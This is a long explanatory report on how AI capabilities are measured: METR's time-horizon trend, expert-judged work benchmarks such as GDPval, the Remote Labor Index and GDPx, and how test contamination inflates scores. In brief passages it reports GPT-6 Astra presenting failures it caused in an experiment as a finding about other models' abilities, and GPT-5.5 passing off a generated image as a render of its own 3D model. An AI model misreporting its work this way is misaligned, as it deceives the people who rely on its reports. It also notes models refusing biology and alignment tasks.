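Most of that acceleration came from the change of tasks. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it concludes that it needs to define more carefully which tasks the suite should represent. METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but when it ran the old tasks in both versions, the differences were fairly small. For example, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other.

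| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

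METR's figures in the table date from January 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements.

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too cautious. But she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and most of their human times were estimates. Opus 4.6 also solved so much of the suite that only a few results determined where its curve crosses 50%, which is why the upper end of its interval is more than five times the 12-hour estimate.

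The graph had effectively reached the limit of what it could measure. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

METR published the next version of its task suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. The paper finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

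### Is every doubling the same size?

Each doubling on the graph represents an equal amount of progress only if tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as their human time doubles, which METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the formula's straight line with a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families, and predicted the results on the rest. The curve made better predictions than a straight line on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be certain.

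Over most of the range, tasks got fairly steadily harder for AI as the time they take a person increased, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide. The finding also raises a problem for the longer suite, because a straight-line fit would not reveal another flat or steep stretch beyond the 30-hour mark if there were one. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that there was no reason to expect newly added long tasks to follow the same line.

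They also estimated an overall ability score for each system, not expressed in units of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This may mean that METR's graph tracks general ability on its tasks very well, but that the hours on its axis are only approximate.

The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical 1-hour task. Its chance might be 97% on an easier 1-hour task and 35% on one that is harder by the same amount. Those two average 66%, so the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time must be shorter than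 an hour. At 50%, the effects of easier and harder tasks cancel out, so the average stays at 50%.

The logic is sound, but a factor of ten looks too large for recent models. Nguyen and Fithian's main model allows for this kind of variation, and its success curves for the strongest systems still nearly match the simple curves. Moss himself expects the error to change forecasts by no more than about a year, since it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

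In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) itself called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought. The curve used to estimate it has only two adjustable numbers, so the top and bottom can't move separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve can flatten, which may lower its 80% horizon even though the model has not become worse at anything.

### Thin evidence on human time

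Even a perfect curve would be only as accurate as the human times it is based on. For 29% of the 228 tasks, experts estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Tasks of eight hours or more matter most for recent models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks.

Some of the substitute times look wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Thomas Kwa of METR replied in a comment that the time horizon is easy to interpret but needs a lot of data, and that good tasks are very expensive to create, so METR had made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This explains why there is little data, but it isn't evidence that the individual times are accurate.

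*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, measured how much the weak human data matter. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the models' intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would have a much larger effect, moving every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before accounting for other uncertainty.

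Another of the reanalysis's corrections, counting people's failed attempts, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, but an attempt abandoned after six hours is also evidence that the task is long.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all human times are too short by the same factor, such as 2.3, a rise from 1 hour to 4 hours becomes a rise from 2.3 hours to 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings. An error can change the trend only if the factor varies with task length.

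According to ErnestScribbler, one such error may be that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. That would make the recorded times for hard tasks too short, and progress would look slower than it is. Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would make progress look faster. So the doubling time is the more trustworthy number, but it is least certain for the latest models, where estimates have largely replaced timings.

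### Tidy tasks and low-context workers

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to check the result. The people it timed were also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters by having contractors make some repairs to METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by a person who already knows the project.

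Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR relies largely on this result in its reply to critics. It concedes that models perform worse on realistic work but sees no evidence that they are improving more slowly at it. The test was limited because it was designed to detect only large differences and even the messier tasks had automatic graders.

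METR found similar exponential growth in other domains and on other benchmarks, though the horizons varied widely. A critic commenting at Transformer, a site that covers AI, objects that this isn't independent confirmation, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. The objection is credible because one of METR's checks used SWE-bench Verified, whose leaked answers and faulty tests could have affected the trend there.

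Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time barely predicted whether AI would succeed, and a 2026 study that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If human time barely predicts success, the curve is nearly flat and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

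METR does not claim that an 8-hour horizon would let AI automate jobs. It points out that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, as the maintainers did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses AI companies' internal data to argue that horizons on the companies' real research work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's graph imply.

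### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR had already seen signs that models were weaker where success is hard to define. In June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The November update therefore includes tasks that depend on judgement and resemble parts of AI research.

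In one of these tasks, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. Designing evaluations is close to the researchers' own job, so they are well placed to say whether they would use the result. But their score is an expert opinion that nobody can confirm by running a test.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being something METR would actually use. The rating is the better evidence of change over time, and it shows clear improvement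 within a year. The staff's verdict better reflects how useful the designs are to METR now.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. No program can determine the right answer, so a model has to tell a good argument from a bad one as a careful reader would.

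These results fit a common explanation of why AI has improved so quickly at coding and mathematics, which is that developers can train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. That is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

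Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" has no natural unit, so it can't be added to the time-horizon trend. To convert such ratings into a time horizon, METR would need to time many people on each task and have experts judge every human and model attempt. It has so far struggled to time people even on its long coding tasks.

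## Professional work judged by human experts

Benchmarks of work such as floor plans, legal memos and advertisements rely on people's judgement because no program can determine whether such work is worth paying for. Some use preference grading, in which an expert compares the model's product with a professional's and picks the better one. In acceptance grading, a judge decides whether a client would accept the work as delivered. In rubric grading, a judge counts how many requirements on a list the product meets.

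The same model can score very differently on these benchmarks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with professionals. In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

### GDPval: choosing between two products

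Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o labeled at least 60% of the tasks the US Labor Department lists for it as digital. This left 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and journalism.

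Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a professional's finished product. At least three people reviewed every task. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file.

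OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and uses them for its human comparisons. Experts in the occupation review the request and the files, then rank the unlabelled products. Each model attempts every task three times and three experts judge each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The most informative score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

In October 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. The data company Mercor has since run newer models on the public tasks and on its own held-out extension. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extension, and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. Mercor may have graded differently from OpenAI, so its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The lower scores on the extension could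 mean that its tasks are harder or that models have become familiar with the public ones.

Appearance strongly affects which product judges choose. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The judges could also sometimes tell which product came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

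OpenAI's researchers used the results to estimate how much time a model could save. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average public task, while GPT-5 needs about four and a half, so the model is 90 times as fast. But someone has to check its product, which takes 109 minutes, and redo the task if the product isn't good enough. If that happens whenever the model fails to win, or 61% of the time, the expected total is

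4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which saves only 11%. With a success rate of 74%, the total would fall to about 220 minutes. Even a model that never failed would leave 109 minutes of checking. The calculation is harsh in one way, because it treats every losing product as worthless, and generous in another, because it leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the checker misses.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

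Mazeika and colleagues, at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and at Scale AI, mostly bought past work instead of commissioning new tasks. They recruited 358 people on the freelancing website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each work sample, which contains the brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. They also added some work from elsewhere online, with the creators' permission. The final benchmark has 240 projects, only ten of which are public.

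The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632. One public project calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations that show their features. Another calls for a new arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for specified instruments.

The team left out projects that require physical work, teamwork or conversations with the client. It also left out work that judges can't assess straight away, such as improving a website's position in search results, or can't easily inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham point out that this last rule skews the benchmark towards video, design and other multimedia work.

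Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item on the list and still fall short of professional standards. So their judges look at the whole product next to the freelancer's and give it one of three ratings:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's work or is much poorer in quality, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
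3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three people judge each product and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3.

The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, meaning it succeeded on six projects. Many failures were basic. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

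By mid-2026 Fable 5 had raised the top rate to 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The remaining faults were often harder to see. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude.

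Better harnesses account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first tests gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the 2026 tests, a model could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because its higher prices would otherwise have stopped it early. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects improvements in both models and harnesses, and how much came from the models alone is unknown.

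### Epoch's own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do tasks from his own job. It failed all of them, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI suggested that people regularly repeat the exercise with tasks from their own work.

The larger version appeared in October as the first of the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model received roughly the context that a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The models therefore had to find information and use ordinary office tools, which is closer to a day at work than working from a prompt that contains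 all the necessary information.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model.

The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so Hong and colleagues don't read 65% as two thirds of the way to automation. Each of these products would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. By this standard, average scores could rise from 65% to 95% without any task becoming ready to hand over to a model, and several tasks might then become ready at about the same time.

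Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that depend on judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

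Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. This is direct evidence of automation, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

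### One set of reports, three scores

The grading rule alone can change a score considerably. In a hypothetical example, a model writes ten market reports for a client. Three graders assess each report: an expert compares it with a professional's version, the client decides whether to accept it, and a judge checks it against a rubric of ten requirements.

| Number of reports | Rubric items met | Version the expert prefers | Client's decision |
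|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | The model's | Accepts |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | Neither (a tie) | Accepts |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | The model's | Sends it back |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | The professional's | Sends it back |

The four reports with eight items are clearer and better laid out than the professional's, but each has a wrong total in an important table. The expert still prefers them overall. The client sends them back because it needs the right total.

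Under preference grading, the model wins or ties on six of the ten reports and scores 60%. Under acceptance grading, it scores 20%. It meets 75 of the 100 rubric items, so it scores 75% with partial credit, but it would score 10% if a report had to meet every item to count. A company could truthfully announce that its model beats or matches professionals on most reports, even though clients would reject four out of five.

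A product can lose to a professional's and still be usable, so acceptance isn't always the stricter test. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 products that had lost. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker, 26% as bad, 3% as catastrophic (a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud), and the remaining 23% as better than the professional's work after all. If these proportions hold for all of GPT-5's losses, more than 80% of its products were usable, about twice its win rate.

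### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

The Remote Labor Index counts a product as a success only if it is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. Its automation rate is therefore similar to a count of wins and ties. This means the grading rules can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores, which must come mainly from differences in the work and the conditions.

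| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public | 11 in October 2026 |
| Typical product | A document, spreadsheet or slide deck | A design, 3D model, video or piece of audio | A graphic, report, data tool or research plan |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | – |
| Information supplied | All of it, in the request and files | All of it, in the brief and files | About what a new employee gets |
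| Meaning of the score | Comparisons won or tied | Projects as good as the freelancer's | Average share of requirements met |
| Best early result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) | No model at the employee standard (November 2026) |

On GDPval, models won less often on longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer, so it rejected calculating time horizons from these projects. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours.

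The type of product seems to matter more. To make a good animation or 3D model, an agent has to operate graphical software, look at or listen to the result, notice what is wrong and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their work in this way. The agents did much better on projects that were mainly writing text or code. Poor early harnesses also lowered the scores, but even with a far better one, Opus 4.8 completed only 8.3% of the projects.

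GDPval is also easier because its prompts usually explain the task in full. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Epoch's tasks also required working out some missing context, which is one reason to take a 65% average there more seriously than a similar score on a test with complete instructions. Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would lead people to do more delegating and checking, but would not automate whole professions.

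### When experts disagree

On GDPval, two experts who judged the same product agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing winners by coin toss would produce 50% agreement, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Random errors mostly average out over hundreds of comparisons, but they still pull win rates towards 50%, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones. Averaging does not remove the effect of a shared preference among experts, for example for attractive slides.

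Agreement was far higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, but this is weak evidence that the judges were reliable, because almost every AI product failed in 2025. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. When judges had to say which of two AI products was better, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI products improved. At a pass rate of 15.8%, random judges would agree only 73% of the time, so a new measurement would be a much better test of the judges' reliability.

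Good work also takes longer to judge than bad work. Judges on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes deciding whether to accept each project, which is enough to find a corrupt file or a video that is half missing. With 240 projects and three judges each, testing a model takes about 140 hours of judging time. A GDPval comparison took over an hour, so 1,980 of them would take one expert roughly a working year. As models stop making obvious mistakes, judging freelance projects will probably become slower and more expensive too.

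The expense keeps the samples small. If the 240 freelance projects are a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's 15.8% has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be luck. GDPval's nine comparisons per task reduce the noise from judges and from the model's inconsistency, but it has only five public tasks per occupation. Epoch's 11 tasks cover five areas, or about two tasks per area. Those tasks can show that current models don't meet Epoch's standard on these jobs, but they are too few to estimate precisely how models would do on research work in general.

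### Replacing the judges with AI

An AI judge would be cheap enough for much larger tests. OpenAI trained one for GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance alone gives about 50%, so the AI judge's agreement with experts exceeded chance by about three quarters as much as the experts' agreement with each other. It was also less reliable when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method.

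The Center for AI Safety had less success with its own judge, which opens both products in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, in line with the human verdicts, but the judge was far too lenient on newer models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
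| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room that was supposed to come from its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator instead, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An AI judge can miss this because checking requires opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry, and AI agents still operate that kind of software badly. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help developers see which of two systems is better. But a company that relied on the AI judge's pass rate would expect two to three times as much usable work as it would get.

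AI judges may be better suited to fact-based work. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. About 90% of its tasks end in a text answer, which a language model checks against a list of separate facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the items on the list are fairly objective. The same method would work poorly for a subjective judgment, such as whether a logo looks professional.

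### Who chooses the tasks

The choice of which paid work to include in a benchmark can affect scores as much as the judging does. OpenAI, which sells AI models, built GDPval from computer tasks that one person can finish from a complete written request, which suits such models. The GDPval paper lists what was left out, including work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index favors products that judges can see or hear, which lowers scores because current models are weak at multimedia work. Mercor used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

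SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, chose high-value fields for its benchmark GDPx, released on 1 November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model, so anyone who wants to track the best models should test them where they will have the most impact. With 14 specialised data companies, SemiAnalysis made 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading, biology and AI systems that improve AI, and deliberately left out government and real estate.

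The tasks are very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%, and by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Kan and colleagues call OpenAI the current king of GDPx. But Astra's 2.9-point lead amounts to about six of the 206 tasks, which is well within sampling error if each task counts as a pass or a fail.

Refusals also affect the ranking, because some models decline tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment for safety reasons and score zero on them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute largely to the other companies' models refusing more often. They therefore published a second ranking that drops those three fields. It also gives partial credit in law and finance, where a task normally counts only if the whole answer passes. They think either ranking could be called correct. A drug company that wants to buy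 a model should count refusals, since a model that won't do the work is no use to it, while a researcher measuring capability should leave them out.

Kan and colleagues' argument for choosing expensive fields is sound if the aim is to separate the strongest models, but that choice makes GDPx a poor guide to ordinary office work. An estate agent deciding whether AI can draft a property listing would learn more from GDPval, whose tasks include real estate, than from a test of chip design.

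## Contamination: when test answers are in the training data

Models scored lower on Mercor's held-out extension of GDPval than on the public tasks. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that test material was in the models' training data. Outsiders usually can't check for this because most AI companies don't publish their training data.

### How test material reaches a model

Companies train language models on text from the web, where test material appears in many forms. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ones. A company may collect a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. The question-and-answer sets that companies use in later stages of training may also include test items, and some developers add them on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also carry a test's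 content and are harder to filter out.

Restricting access to a test only partly protects it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that anyone with access can upload an open copy. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a restricted test can also enter training data indirectly, for instance when a company trains a model on the output of another model that was exposed to the test.

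Coding tests that come from public projects can leak into training data even if nobody copies the benchmark, because the project's history contains the human fix and the release notes may describe it. Sometimes the fault report given to the model also contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches that an early agent wrote for SWE-bench. The check found the complete solution in about a third of the fault reports.

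Test questions can end up in training data even when developers try to keep them out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training sets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Nobody outside the company could have found such an error in a closed model, because they couldn't have searched its training data.

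### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the kind of task that a benchmark contains. A fifth of the tasks have leaked, and the model solves 95% of those. Its reported score is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%,

which is 7 points too high. The inflation equals the share of leaked tasks times the improvement that the leak brings on them, here 0.2 × 35 points. A model that could already solve 90% of the tasks would gain only 1 point from the same leak. Its 30-point lead over the weaker model would shrink to 24 points.

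If evaluators knew which tasks had leaked, they could score the model on only the others, but those may be harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy programming-contest problems were more likely than hard ones to have a counterpart in the training data, so a lower score on the tasks that hadn't leaked partly reflects their difficulty.

### Six ways to look for a leak

In the oldest method, text overlap, a developer searches the training data for strings that also appear in the test and deletes the documents that contain them. The filter for GPT-3 matched runs of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 matched runs of 50 characters. This method requires access to the training data and misses reworded test items. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general one, in different words. They found at least one for every problem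 in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the contest site Codeforces. When they ran the published filters on these examples, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

Designers can also put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then filter any document that contains it out of their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data probably included at least one of the files. But the marker is lost when someone copies a question without it, and bug fixes on GitHub never contained one. The marker also can't keep the files out of the training data if a developer chooses not to filter.

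A third approach is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask it to continue. A long word-for-word continuation is strong evidence of a leak, but failure to produce one is only weak evidence against a leak, because a model may have learned an answer that it can't recite. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes that later stages of training can also hide the traces of a leak. A model that remembers an answer doesn't always benefit from it. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that when a model misjudged where a bug was, it didn't apply its memorized patch in the right place.

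Evaluators can compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A sharp drop after that date suggests contamination, unless the newer tasks are harder. For example, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 repair tasks that appeared after its release. The two sets of tasks come from different collections, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to contamination.

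A more rigorous test uses the order of the items. A benchmark's published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than a random shuffle. An examiner calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole test in its published order and in, say, 99 shuffles. If the published order scores highest, that is evidence of contamination, because an uncontaminated model would produce this result only 1% of the time. According to Singh, this kind of test gives an exact guarantee against false alarms. However, it needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it misses items that leaked one at a time or in a different order.

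The most widely applicable way to check for contamination is to write a second test with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two. This works on any model and needs no access to training data. However, writing a new test is expensive, and a gap between the scores can come from training on similar questions as well as from leaked answers.

### GSM1k, a twin for school maths

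*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces a new test set built to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. People wrote all 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people were shown one new problem and four from GSM8K, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

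The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Either their makers had filtered their training data better, or the models were good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop, and a company is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one of its models.

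Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Leaks did not fully account for the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model family whose training data was known to contain a few leaked test questions showed almost no drop.

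### Recalling SWE-bench

Having seen the answer in training can save an agent much more work on a repair to a large program than on a school maths problem. The repair has far more details to remember, while a capable model can work out the short maths answer itself.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For tasks from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the best result was 53% according to the paper's abstract and 56% according to its chart.

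Experienced programmers know where things are in a popular program too, so knowing this isn't cheating. Some bug reports also name the file. The more telling comparison is with newer bugs from the same projects as SWE-bench, on which o3's accuracy was 59%. Excluding reports that named the file, its accuracy was 70% on Verified and 50% on the newer bugs. Changes in the projects could explain some of the remaining difference, but general knowledge of their layout doesn't explain why o3 was most accurate on the benchmark's own tasks.

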